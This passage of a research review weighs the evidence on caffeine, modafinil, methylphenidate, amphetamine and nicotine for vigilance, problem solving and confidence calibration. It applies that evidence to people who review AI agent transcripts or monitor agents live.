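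The regular drinkers were slower on average across the reaction-time tests than 22 people who did not usually drink morning coffee, but only when they had skipped their coffee. This would be expected if coffee mainly restores normal speed. But the participants knew whether they had had coffee, and the researchers had recruited regular drinkers with the question "Do you need coffee in the morning?" People who answer yes may expect to do badly without it. In another experiment, *Effects of Caffeine and Acute Aerobic Exercise on Working Memory*, 12 hours without caffeine caused withdrawal symptoms but didn't reduce working memory.

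A third method is to give regular users one dose to end any withdrawal and then test whether another dose helps. *Effects of repeated doses of caffeine on performance and alertness* (2007) used repeated doses and a comparison with non-consumers, and concluded that relief from withdrawal did not explain caffeine's effects. But *Caffeine and alertness in defense of withdrawal reversal* points out that the first dose in such experiments may have been too small to end withdrawal completely, in which case the second would just relieve the remaining withdrawal.

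Withdrawal is a poor explanation for the benefits in very tired people. Most of Kamimori's soldiers consumed little caffeine, and they had gone without it for well over a day before their first dose, so any withdrawal should have begun to fade. Caffeine still improved scores on the two-hour watch among soldiers who normally had less than 50 mg a day. There were only eleven of them, but a larger trial supports the result. In *Relationship between Habitual Caffeine Consumption, Attentional Performance, and Individual Alpha Frequency*, Quiquempoix, Drogou and colleagues (2023) kept 37 people awake on both caffeine and a placebo, and caffeine's effect on PVT response times did not depend on how much they usually consumed.

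The men in the cycling experiment also responded faster, even though they hardly used caffeine, so withdrawal cannot explain every benefit in rested people either. But a rested reviewer who drinks coffee every day probably gets less from it than most trials suggest. Skipping the usual cup could slow that reviewer down, although there is little evidence that it would make their judgements less accurate.

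### Losing one's place after coffee

Stepan, Altmann and Fenn tested whether caffeine prevents placekeeping errors as well as lapses. *Coffee can't fix all the cognitive impairments* (Young, 2022) reports that the published experiment had 276 students. As in the experiment in the previous section, the students did the PVT and UNRAVEL, the seven-step task with interruptions, before and after a night spent either at home or awake in the laboratory. Half an hour before the morning tests, each student took a capsule containing either 200 mg of caffeine or a placebo.

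Stepan's earlier dissertation reports the results in more detail and includes another 71 students who stayed awake and took three doses of 100 mg during the night. The table combines them with the students who stayed awake and took a single dose, and leaves out 26 students who failed to meet UNRAVEL's accuracy standard in the morning.

| Group | Lapses, evening → morning | Wrong step after an interruption, evening → morning |
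|---|---|---|
| Slept, placebo | 5.5 → 8.1 | 14% → 14% |
| Slept, caffeine | 5.4 → 5.0 | 19% → 16% |
| Stayed awake, placebo | 3.9 → 12.3 | 13% → 20% |
| Stayed awake, caffeine | 5.1 → 9.1 | 15% → 19% |

After a night awake, students on caffeine had about as many lapses as rested students on a placebo. Caffeine helped rested students by a similar amount, and rested students on caffeine had the fewest lapses. Stepan concludes that caffeine eliminated the effect of sleep loss on attention, but it might be more accurate to say that caffeine made up for the lost sleep by adding a benefit that rested people can also get. A tired reviewer with coffee would still be at a disadvantage to a rested one with coffee.

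Caffeine had no statistically significant effect on placekeeping errors, either just after an interruption or on other steps. Among the students who stayed awake, the error rate after an interruption rose by seven percentage points on the placebo and four on caffeine. Caffeine may therefore have helped slightly, but most of the harm remained. There was no clear difference on either task between taking one larger dose in the morning and taking three smaller ones overnight.

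Caffeine did help the students who were doing worst. Of the students who stayed awake, 10 of 142 on caffeine failed the accuracy standard in the morning, compared with 16 of 77 on a placebo, as mentioned in the previous section. Caffeine may have improved either their ability to do the task or their willingness to try.

### Faster answers and correct answers

These researchers and those who ran the military trials mostly measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the benefit for complex cognition in the military trials. The military figure appears to rest on three results from two trials: the time taken to answer reasoning questions, the time taken to complete a learning test, and the number of correct responses in a four-choice reaction test, which depends heavily on alertness. UNRAVEL, by contrast, measures whether people remember which step comes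 next.

Wang's team used the reasoning times from Kamimori's experiment but not the number of correct answers, which was slightly lower with caffeine. A combined measure of accuracy might have shown a smaller benefit or none. The military estimate is also imprecise. The lower end of its confidence interval (0.16) would be consistent with the small improvement Stepan's students may have had.

The participants were also tired to different degrees. Stepan's students had missed one night of sleep, while the navy trainees in one of the two military trials had gone about 72 hours without sleep during an exhausting course. People that tired may do badly on any test because they can barely stay awake, so caffeine could improve their scores even on tests of reasoning or learning. This would be the same kind of benefit that kept more of Stepan's students above the accuracy standard.

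Speed matters more in some types of review than in others. Someone watching an agent live may have only a few seconds to stop it, so responding faster could prevent damage. For someone auditing a finished log, deciding correctly matters far more than deciding half a second sooner.

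## Modafinil, methylphenidate, amphetamine and nicotine

Modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine are prescription drugs that some healthy people take hoping to concentrate better. Nicotine is also a stimulant, and adults can buy it freely in most countries. In rested people, these drugs have small or uncertain effects on attention. In sleep-deprived people, modafinil and amphetamine restore alertness about as well as caffeine does, and modafinil lasts longer. On hard problems, the prescription drugs tend to make people work longer, often without better results.

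### How the drugs act and how long they last

Nerve cells signal to one another with chemical messengers and then take them back for reuse. Methylphenidate, best known by the brand name Ritalin, blocks the transporter that takes back dopamine and, more weakly, the one that takes back noradrenaline. Both messengers then stay active longer. Amphetamine has the same effect and also makes nerve cells release more dopamine. Most trials use a form called dextroamphetamine (d-amphetamine).

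Modafinil is harder to explain. It weakly blocks the dopamine transporter, and Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, say it also indirectly raises histamine and orexin, messengers that help keep people awake. Nicotine attaches to receptors for the messenger acetylcholine. According to *Phytochemicals for Improving Aspects of Cognitive Function and Psychological State*, this leads to the release of several other messengers, including dopamine and noradrenaline.

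The drugs differ a lot in how long they last. Modafinil peaks in the blood after two to four hours and has a half-life of 12 to 15 hours. By the formula in the previous section, 63% to 69% of a dose remains after eight hours, compared with 25% to 40% for caffeine with a half-life of four to six hours. D-amphetamine peaks after about three hours and has a half-life of roughly ten. Ordinary methylphenidate peaks after about two hours and has a half-life of about three, so a morning dose does little by evening. Nicotine's half-life is about two hours.

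Stimulants may not act on attention directly. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 5,795 American children, 337 of whom had taken a prescription stimulant that morning. The scans measured which parts of the brain were active together. The children on stimulants differed from the rest in networks linked to arousal and reward, and the differences resembled the effect of longer sleep. The researchers found no difference in the networks that direct attention, although they estimated a 95% chance of detecting one. They then gave methylphenidate to five healthy adults and saw similar changes.

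On this account, a stimulant makes a person more awake and makes the task feel more worth doing. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) describes research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate increased people's interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. That would fit the theory that attention drifts during a long watch because other things start to seem more worthwhile. It would also mean that a stimulant could keep a reviewer working on the log without making them better at reading it.

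### Treatment and enhancement

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) take methylphenidate to treat a condition that makes attention hard to control, and people with narcolepsy, who fall asleep involuntarily during the day, may take modafinil. For these patients, the comparison is with how they function untreated. A healthy person who takes either drug to get through a pile of transcripts is attempting enhancement, which means trying to do better than their normal best.

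Some reviewers will already be taking prescribed stimulants. Kay and colleagues estimate that 6.1% of Americans use them. Most of the trials in this section excluded people with psychiatric or neurological conditions, so their results do not apply to these reviewers. For example, a finding that methylphenidate slows healthy students on a puzzle is not evidence that a reviewer with ADHD would work better without it.

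One explanation for the difference is that performance follows an inverted U. People do best with moderate dopamine and noradrenaline activity, and worse with too little or too much. Someone who starts with too little improves after a dose, while someone already near the peak may gain nothing or get worse.

The data on American children fit this idea. Children with ADHD who took a stimulant had better school grades and test scores than those who did not. Among children without ADHD who slept enough, those on stimulants did no better, although they responded about 100 milliseconds faster on a memory task. Children who slept too little also had better grades if they took a stimulant. But these data are observational, so families who obtained a prescription may have differed in other ways.

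Tired healthy people differ from both patients and the well rested because they have temporarily lost some of their ability, and a stimulant may restore part of it. An engineer on a night shift could therefore benefit from a drug that would do almost nothing for the same engineer when rested.

The law also treats the drugs differently from coffee. *The impact of neuroscience on society* explains that amphetamine and methylphenidate are legal only on prescription because of their potential for abuse. Modafinil is less likely to be abused and is less tightly controlled, but it also requires a prescription in countries such as the UK and the US.

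### Rested healthy people

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of rested adults, most of whom took a single dose. The table gives standardized mean differences (SMDs) for all tests together and for sustained attention alone. A positive SMD means people did better on the drug.

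| Drug | Studies | All tests (95% confidence interval) | Sustained attention (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | −0.13 (−0.52 to 0.26) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 0.42 (about 0.19 to 0.65) |
| D-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | 1.08 (−0.40 to 2.55) |

The interval for methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention is recalculated from the published test statistic. The paper gives −0.36 to 0.42, which is probably a copying error because it gives the same interval for selective attention.

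Modafinil's overall effect is tiny. A random person on the drug would outscore a random person on a placebo about 53% of the time. The drug clearly improved only the ability to replace old information in working memory with new (SMD 0.28), and that result depended on individual studies. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combined 19 trials in people who were not short of sleep and found nearly the same overall effect, 0.10. It found no difference between 100 mg and 200 mg doses.

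Methylphenidate has the best evidence of a benefit for vigilance in rested people. Its SMD of 0.42 means that someone taking it would outscore someone on a placebo about 62% of the time, but this estimate comes from only five studies. Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary figures. Many of those reported no effect, so the true benefits of all three drugs may be smaller.

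They conclude that d-amphetamine produces no improvement and that researchers can probably stop considering it as an enhancer. Their figures don't support so firm a conclusion. The drug's overall estimate is the same as methylphenidate's but far less precise. Its estimate for sustained attention is large, but comes from three studies whose results varied so much that the drug might be anything from very helpful to somewhat harmful.

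A more recent experiment with a closely related drug suggests that amphetamines can help. Lyu, Corriveau and colleagues (2025), in *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal*, gave healthy adults aged 18 to 35 either a placebo or 20 mg of methamphetamine, which American doctors can prescribe for ADHD. For ten minutes, participants watched photographs fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a button for cities and held back for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. Their sensitivity (d′) was higher on the drug. Because d′ reflects both kinds of error, this is better evidence than a faster reaction time. But mountains are easy to tell from cities, so the difficulty lay in keeping up with the pace.

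Only one of these trials compared prescription drugs with caffeine in rested people. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020) divided 48 healthy young men into three groups of 16. Each man took a placebo on one day and his group's drug on another. The drugs were 20 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil and 200 mg of caffeine. An hour and a half later, the men began a long series of tests that ended with the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT).

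Only caffeine significantly improved speed on the PVT. Average response time fell from 412 to 391 milliseconds on methylphenidate, but with so few men this could have been chance. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the benefit that Roberts and colleagues found, but it gives a reviewer little reason to expect more from methylphenidate than from coffee. The men also felt less tired on methylphenidate, and a day later they remembered about 21 of 72 words they had learned on the drug, compared with 14 on the placebo. Modafinil made no significant difference to any test.

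### Nicotine and withdrawal

Studies of nicotine have the same problem as studies of caffeine. Many tested smokers who had gone without cigarettes, so nicotine may simply have relieved their withdrawal. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* (Heishman, Kleykamp and Singleton, 2010) avoided this by combining 41 placebo-controlled laboratory studies of only non-smokers or smokers who had abstained for two hours at most.

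Nicotine improved fine movement, some kinds of attention and some kinds of memory, with effect sizes between 0.16 and 0.44. People became both faster and more accurate on tasks that required staying alert for a signal. On working memory tasks, they became faster but not detectably more accurate. These benefits are modest, similar in size to those of methylphenidate in rested people. The researchers conclude that they are real improvements rather than relief from withdrawal.

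However, several experiments covered in the review *Chronic Cigarette Smoking* found that non-smokers performed worse after nicotine. The review also reports that withdrawal does not usually impair smokers' thinking until 8 to 12 hours after their last dose. A smoker who has a cigarette before an ordinary shift is therefore unlikely to miss faults because of withdrawal. On a twelve-hour shift without a break to smoke, withdrawal might begin just as tiredness becomes a problem.

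### Tired healthy people

Stimulants look more useful when people would normally be asleep. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022) tested 32 members of the Dutch air force, including 21 pilots, on three nights. At midnight, after a median of 17 hours awake, participants took 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo. They then did the same set of tests six times between 1 and 8 a.m. Two participants missed the caffeine night.

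Participants also did a ten-minute task that is somewhat closer than the PVT to watching an agent. They used a joystick to hold a drifting blue dot in place while a square and a diamond alternated once a second, and pressed a key when a hexagon occasionally appeared instead. The table shows when the drugs made a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Modafinil better than placebo | Caffeine better than placebo | Modafinil better than caffeine |
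|---|---|---|---|
| PVT speed | From 2 a.m. | From 2 a.m. | 6 and 8 a.m. |
| PVT lapses | From 2 a.m. | From 2 a.m. | 8 a.m. |
| Missed hexagons | 6 and 8 a.m. | 6 and 8 a.m. | No difference reported |
| Felt sleepiness | From 4 a.m. | 4 and 6 a.m. | 8 a.m. |

Caffeine and modafinil worked about equally well for most of the night. Modafinil did better towards morning because more of it was left in the blood. Between 3 and 8 a.m., the median blood level of caffeine fell by about a third, while that of modafinil was the same at the end as at the start. Someone who started watching logs at midnight might do equally well on either drug for the first six hours. After that, a second dose of caffeine could change the comparison, but the trial did not test one.

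The crew missed fewer hexagons in the early morning with either drug, which is the most relevant result for review. However, the main measures did not include false alarms, so the crew may have seen more hexagons or just become more willing to press the key. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues note that the benefits were clearer on the PVT than on the joystick task. They suggest that the harder task may have motivated people to stay awake even without a drug.

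Expectation may also have contributed. Participants correctly guessed which capsule they had taken 57% of the time, while random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. The researchers still treat the 57% figure as a sign that the blinding worked.

Three drugs again performed alike after much longer without sleep. Wesensten and colleagues (2005), in *Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation*, kept 48 young adults awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours, shortly before midnight, each took 600 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of d-amphetamine, 400 mg of modafinil or a placebo. All three drugs improved speed on the PVT and objective measures of alertness. They were about equally effective for two to four hours, after which the benefit lasted longer with drugs that the body clears more slowly.

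Participants also took tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan, switch between rules and hold back a habitual response. Caffeine and modafinil improved performance on some tests, while d-amphetamine appeared to make it worse on others. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could not establish whether the drugs really differ. Still, as in the placekeeping experiment with caffeine, a drug that restored quick responses did not reliably restore more complicated thinking.

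A stimulant also cannot replace sleep indefinitely. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* describes a systematic review in which modafinil helped sleep-deprived people more than rested ones, but repeated doses did not stop their performance from declining as the sleep loss continued. A team that relied on stimulants instead of sleep to cover a week of overnight incidents would probably miss more faults by the end of the week.

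### The knapsack problem

All these tests are simple, and a drug's benefits might appear only when people have to think hard. According to Roberts and colleagues, Battleday and Brem reviewed studies of rested people and thought modafinil's benefits were more reliable on complex tasks. However, it is difficult to find a complex task with an answer that researchers can score.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used the knapsack problem. A person has a bag with a weight limit and a set of items, each with a weight and a value. They have to choose the items that are worth the most in total without exceeding the limit. In symbols, with item i having weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, and xᵢ equal to 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it stays out:

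maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ W

The obvious method is to keep adding the item with the most value for its weight until nothing else fits. Computer scientists call this the greedy algorithm, and it often fails. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 12, while B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth 9. Item A has the most value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for B or C, so the total is 12. Packing B and C instead gives a total of 18.

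With 12 items there are 4,096 possible selections, too many for a person to check one by one, so a good solver needs a system for deciding what to try next. That makes the problem a better model of searching code for a subtle bug than a reaction-time test is, although the solver doesn't have to detect rare signals or flag anything.

Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one on each of four days at least a week apart, in an order that varied between people. These drug doses are at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Ninety minutes after each dose, participants tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen kept track of total weight and value, but participants were not told whether their answers were right.

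| Change compared with placebo | Methylphenidate | D-amphetamine | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 29 seconds longer | 19 seconds longer | 9 seconds longer, possibly chance |
| Items moved in or out of the bag | 6.1 more | 7.2 more | 1.9 more, possibly chance |
| Value gained per move | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The extra effort did not improve the results. Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this rate, though the estimate was slightly lower. The total value they reached was also a little lower on the drugs. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. The University of Cambridge's account of the trial puts the average increase in time on methylphenidate at around 50%.

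Some of the fall in value per move is arithmetic. If two people end with equally valuable bags, the one who made more moves must have gained less per move. The first full bag that participants put together, before they began swapping items, is better evidence of poorer thinking. It had fewer items in common with the best solution when participants were on the drugs. Bowman and colleagues infer that people searched less systematically.

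The drugs also seemed to affect good and poor performers differently. People whose gain per move was above average on the placebo tended to be below average on each drug, and vice versa. The correlation was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for d-amphetamine. According to the Cambridge account, people in the top quarter on the placebo regularly fell to the bottom quarter on methylphenidate, while poorer performers improved only occasionally and slightly.

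Bowman and colleagues reject regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by ordinary ones, as an explanation for this because they randomised the order of the sessions. Random order doesn't quite rule it out, because anyone whose placebo session went unusually well would probably do less well on another day, whichever came first. That could bring the best performers back towards the average, but it shouldn't push them below it. So there is some reason to think skilled people have more to lose, though with only 40 participants it would be good to see the result repeated.

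Participants also did standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and self-control. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would affect their knapsack work. An organisation therefore could not use the PVT to find out whether a stimulant would help a particular reviewer find difficult faults.

### Stimulants and chess

A chess trial at first seems to show the opposite. Andreas Franke, Klaus Lieb and colleagues gave 39 male chess players two doses a day of modafinil (200 mg each), methylphenidate (20 mg each), caffeine (200 mg each) or a placebo. Each player had 15 minutes for all his moves in a game and played against a computer program set to match his strength (McClain, 2017, in *Proven*). The players completed 3,059 games over four days.

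When the researchers counted every game, none of the three drugs made a difference to the results. Players slowed down on all three and lost more games by running out of time. Learning & the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* reports that average thinking time per game was about a quarter longer on the drugs, rising from 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo to 9 minutes 13 seconds.

The researchers then removed the 183 games lost on time and adjusted for game length. In the remaining 2,876 games, players scored significantly better on modafinil and methylphenidate. The improvement with caffeine was smaller and, according to ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), could have been due to chance.

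Reported gains vary. McClain gives 15% for modafinil, 13% for methylphenidate and 9% for caffeine. Wessendorf (2026), in *Doping im Schachsport*, gives a range of 3.1% to 5.9% and notes that this could be worth half a point in a nine-round tournament. The figures are compatible if McClain's are relative and Wessendorf's are percentage points. For a player who normally scores 40%, a 15% improvement is six percentage points.

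Excluding games after the fact is questionable. If a player scores 40 points from 100 games on placebo and loses 4 of them on time, excluding those 4 makes his score 40 out of 96, or 41.7%. If he again scores 40 out of 100 on a drug but loses 8 on time, his adjusted score is 40 out of 92, or 43.5%. He appears to have improved although he scored no more points. The games lost on time may also have been the hardest, which players might have lost anyway. Excluding them could therefore account for part of the reported gain.

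Franke and colleagues think the drugs made players more able or willing to spend time on a decision, so they calculated more thoroughly. They don't claim that the drugs improved the quality of thought per minute. The knapsack trial also found increased effort, but the two studies' results differ on whether the extra effort helped.

Experience is a more likely reason for the disagreement than time limits, though neither trial tested this explanation. Competitive chess players have practised using an extra minute to look further ahead along the most promising lines. Most people have no such routine for packing a virtual bag, and they got no feedback from which to develop one, so more time may just have meant more trial and error. Time limits don't explain the disagreement because the four-minute limit stopped people in only about 1% of knapsack attempts, and they spent more time without benefit.

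### When slower review helps

Reviewers with a good method might use extra persistence as the chess players did. Most people who missed silent defects in the Python experiment had made only basic or general checks. A drug that kept them at the task might have led some to find a more revealing test, but it might equally have led them to rerun the same uninformative examples. The knapsack result makes the second outcome plausible.

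Slowing down also leaves more transcripts unread when there is more to review than time allows. For example, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each transcript can read 100 in five hours, and might catch 70% of the faults in them. If a stimulant makes them take 25% longer per transcript, as it did with the chess players, they read only 80 and must find 87.5% of the faults in those to catch as many as before. If they take 50% longer, as people on methylphenidate did in the knapsack trial, they read 67 and can't catch as many even if they find every fault in them.

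Someone watching an agent live is, like a player with a running clock, short of time. If the agent is about to overwrite a customer table at 5 a.m., a reviewer on modafinil is more likely to be awake and to notice, which is most of what the job requires. But if they then spend an extra half minute considering whether the change is legitimate, the agent will have finished. If the system paused before such actions, the delay would do no harm.

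The case for slowing down is strongest when people barely read what they approve, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. If stimulants make dull work feel more worthwhile, they might lead some of these people to read a command before accepting it, which would add only a few seconds. No trial has tested this. Prompts that appear less often or make the danger obvious would address the same problem without drugs.

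## Side effects of stimulants on judgement, sleep and health

Reviewers have to question their own judgements as well as the AI's work, so a drug that made them more confident but no more accurate would be particularly harmful. They would probably not notice that they had become overconfident. An early finding suggests that modafinil may have this effect in sleep-deprived people, but later experiments only partly support it. Stimulants can also reduce sleep, which brings back the lapses in attention that people took them to prevent. Serious medical complications are rare in healthy adults, but a rested reviewer gains little by taking the risk.

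### How researchers score confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers ask people to make many decisions and to say after each one how likely it is to be correct. If there are two possible answers, 50% means a guess and 100% means certainty. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, set out three scores:

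overconfidence = average confidence − share of decisions that are correct

calibration score = (1/n) Σ nⱼ(cⱼ − pⱼ)²

resolution = (1/n) Σ nⱼ(pⱼ − p)²

Here n is the number of decisions and p is the share that are correct. A person makes nⱼ of the decisions at confidence level cⱼ, and pⱼ is the share of those that are correct. A calibration score of 0 is perfect. Resolution is higher when people's confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

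Suppose a reviewer judges 100 agent actions. They are 70% sure about 50 of them and get 30 right, and 90% sure about the other 50 and get 40 right. Their average confidence is 80% and their accuracy is 70%, so they are overconfident by 10 percentage points. Their calibration score and resolution are both 0.01. A second reviewer is 70% sure about every action and gets 70 right. This reviewer is perfectly calibrated but has a resolution of 0, so a colleague can't use their confidence to find the 30 wrong decisions. With the first reviewer, a colleague can start by checking the 50 less confident decisions, which contain 20 of the 30 errors.

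Difficulty also affects confidence. In Baranski and Petrusic's experiments, people who compared distances or looked for small gaps in shapes were underconfident when the judgements were easy and overconfident when they were hard. Feedback after every answer on hard tasks improved their resolution but not their calibration. Similarly, seeing their earlier results barely lowered the confidence of the programmers who missed silent defects in the Python study.

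### Modafinil and overconfidence

The main evidence that a stimulant can distort self-monitoring comes from Baranski and Pigeau (1997), who studied people doing mental work through 64 hours without sleep. Participants took 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of d-amphetamine or a placebo, then did a visual judgement task and difficult mental additions. The placebo group got much worse as the hours passed, especially at night, but both they and the d-amphetamine group remained good judges of their own performance. People on modafinil overestimated their performance, most strongly two to four hours after a dose.

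Task difficulty is unlikely to explain the overconfidence of people on modafinil. Hard tasks tend to make people overconfident, but the tasks should have been hardest for the exhausted people on the placebo, whose self-monitoring hardly changed. Modafinil counteracts the effects of sleep loss on performance, so it should have made the tasks easier and overconfidence less likely.

The trial appears to be the one reported in *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work. I* (1995), which had 41 military participants, or about 14 per treatment. With groups that small, a few naturally confident people could affect the result. But their temperament would not explain why the overconfidence was strongest two to four hours after a dose, when modafinil peaks in the blood.

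Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, then looked for the same effect in 18 rested adults. Each took a placebo and about 300 mg of modafinil on different occasions. The drug improved reaction time and vigilance, and participants' confidence in individual answers stayed well calibrated. When they judged their performance on a whole task, they tended towards overconfidence on modafinil, but the difference could have been due to chance. A trial this small could easily miss a small effect, but it gives little reason to expect marked overconfidence in a reviewer who has slept.

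*Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008) tested 16 people who stayed up all night twice and took 300 mg of modafinil or a placebo at 2:30 or 3:30 a.m. Two hours later they drove a simulator. On modafinil they kept to their lane better, but the drug helped less with speed control, reaction time on a second task and staying on the road. They also rated their driving more highly. The researchers suspected overconfidence on short trips, though the higher ratings were partly justified because some aspects of their driving had improved.

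The most recent of these studies is harder to interpret than it appears from its summary. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) asked 11 Belgian military student pilots to stay awake at home for two nights at least ten days apart. The students took 200 mg of modafinil at 8 p.m. and again at 4 a.m. on one night, and a placebo on the other. They predicted their performance before each psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) and rated it afterwards.

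On the placebo, pilots who rated themselves higher tended to respond faster. The correlation with response time was −0.35 for predictions and −0.47 for ratings afterwards. The researchers found no significant correlation when the pilots took modafinil, and concluded that the pilots overestimated themselves. But a correlation measures something closer to resolution, meaning how well ratings distinguish better performance from worse, than to overconfidence. Ratings that were always 20 points too high could still correlate perfectly with performance.

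The pilots' performance also changed less on modafinil, so they had less to notice. Their average response time ranged from 318 to 338 milliseconds over the day and night, compared with 326 to 383 on the placebo. Van Cutsem and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite an earlier study in which modafinil did not affect confidence. All 11 pilots correctly guessed when they had taken modafinil, so their expectations may also have influenced their ratings.

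On the placebo, seven pilots said at least once that they were not safe to fly, compared with four on modafinil. Nobody tested their flying on the drug, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was misplaced. It might have been reasonable, because they responded faster on modafinil for much of the night.

Overconfidence is therefore a plausible risk for someone who takes a large dose of modafinil after a long time awake. It is much less likely in a rested person. None of these studies involved reviewing AI outputs.

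The Belgian study also measured how consistently modafinil helped each pilot from one test to the next. Differences between pilots accounted for about 90% of the variation in the drug's effect on response time, and differences between tests for only 10%. For its effect on how sleepy pilots felt, the share due to differences between pilots was just 19%. How much less sleepy someone feels on modafinil is therefore a poor guide to how much faster it makes them respond. But each pilot took modafinil on only one night, so the results don't show that the same person would benefit as much a month later.

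### Why an overconfident reviewer may not ask for help

People usually ask for a second opinion when they are unsure. A reviewer who consults a colleague whenever they are less than 80% sure would do so for a decision they rate at 75%. If a drug adds ten percentage points to their confidence, they rate the same decision at 85% and don't consult the colleague, although the decision is just as likely to be wrong.

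Experiments without drugs support part of this account. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people could look at the evidence again before settling on an answer. They did so more often when they were less confident, even after controlling for accuracy and speed. *Thinking without knowing* describes similar results from other fields. For example, home buyers who thought they knew more about mortgages were less likely to use an educational website, and spent less time there if they did.

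Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, studied a task closer to a reviewer's work. They asked 86 American students to diagnose imaginary patients from an initial symptom. Some students studied a list of illnesses for five minutes and then gave it back, some could keep the list, and some never saw it. In the second part, students could ask for more symptoms after each diagnosis.

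| Group | Overconfidence after first symptom | Asked for a second symptom | Asked for a third symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 16 points | 60% | 45% |
| List for five minutes | 28 points | 42% | 33% |
| List throughout | 12 points | 60% | 61% |

The students who had briefly seen the list were the most overconfident and asked for the least information. But their diagnoses in this part were about as accurate as everyone else's, so asking for less did no measurable harm. They may also have asked for less because they felt they had already done their reading. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that there is little direct evidence on how distorted confidence affects the search for information. None of the modafinil trials counted how often people asked for help.

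Stimulants may raise confidence partly by improving mood. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, found that people became overconfident after an unexpected gift, but not if they also answered questions that made them reflect on their mood. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug improved well-being without improving performance on any cognitive test. But mood is at best part of the explanation, because d-amphetamine also tends to lift mood and did not disturb self-monitoring during the 64 hours awake.

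An organisation can rely less on reviewers' confidence by sending a random sample of their decisions to a second reader. This would also catch some of the confident mistakes that people make without drugs.

### Flexibility, distraction and risk

According to *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, methylphenidate has been found to help people ignore distractions but make them worse at replacing old information in working memory with new. Suppose a user tells an agent on line 40 of a transcript to leave the customer table alone, then on line 300 gives it permission to add a column. A reviewer on methylphenidate might read steadily despite noise but still judge the agent by the old instruction. No study has tested this, and other stimulants may not have the same effect. In the meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues, modafinil slightly improved this kind of updating.

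Methylphenidate does not make everyone less flexible. *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* tested 102 healthy volunteers on a task in which they learned which choices were rewarded and then had to adapt when the rules reversed. A 20 mg dose did not change their performance after the reversal, but it improved learning in people with a large working memory capacity, who became less likely to overreact to a single result.

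Other experiments found more benefit at the opposite end of the scale. *Prescription stimulants in individuals with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, a review, describes one in which people with the lowest working memory scores on a placebo improved most on methylphenidate. Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026), in *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, report that working memory capacity also determines whether the drug helps or harms people's control over the automatic tendency to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment. Because these results are mixed, a manager could not use a memory test to decide who would review better on the drug.

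A person's response to one stimulant may not predict their response to another. In the knapsack trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who searched relatively productively on modafinil also tended to do so on d-amphetamine (correlation 0.70). But those who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do badly on d-amphetamine, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. Bowman and colleagues also note that random exploration can be useful when outcomes are uncertain, though it would probably not help much in a search for a subtle bug.

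The evidence on risk-taking is even weaker. *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) stimulant medications as cognitive enhancers* describes an experiment by Agay and colleagues with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks and learn which ones lose money in the long run. Methylphenidate made no difference on the standard version. On a modified version, it led people without ADHD to make more risky choices but did not affect people with ADHD. The effect appeared in only one version of a card game, so it is weak evidence about judgement at work.

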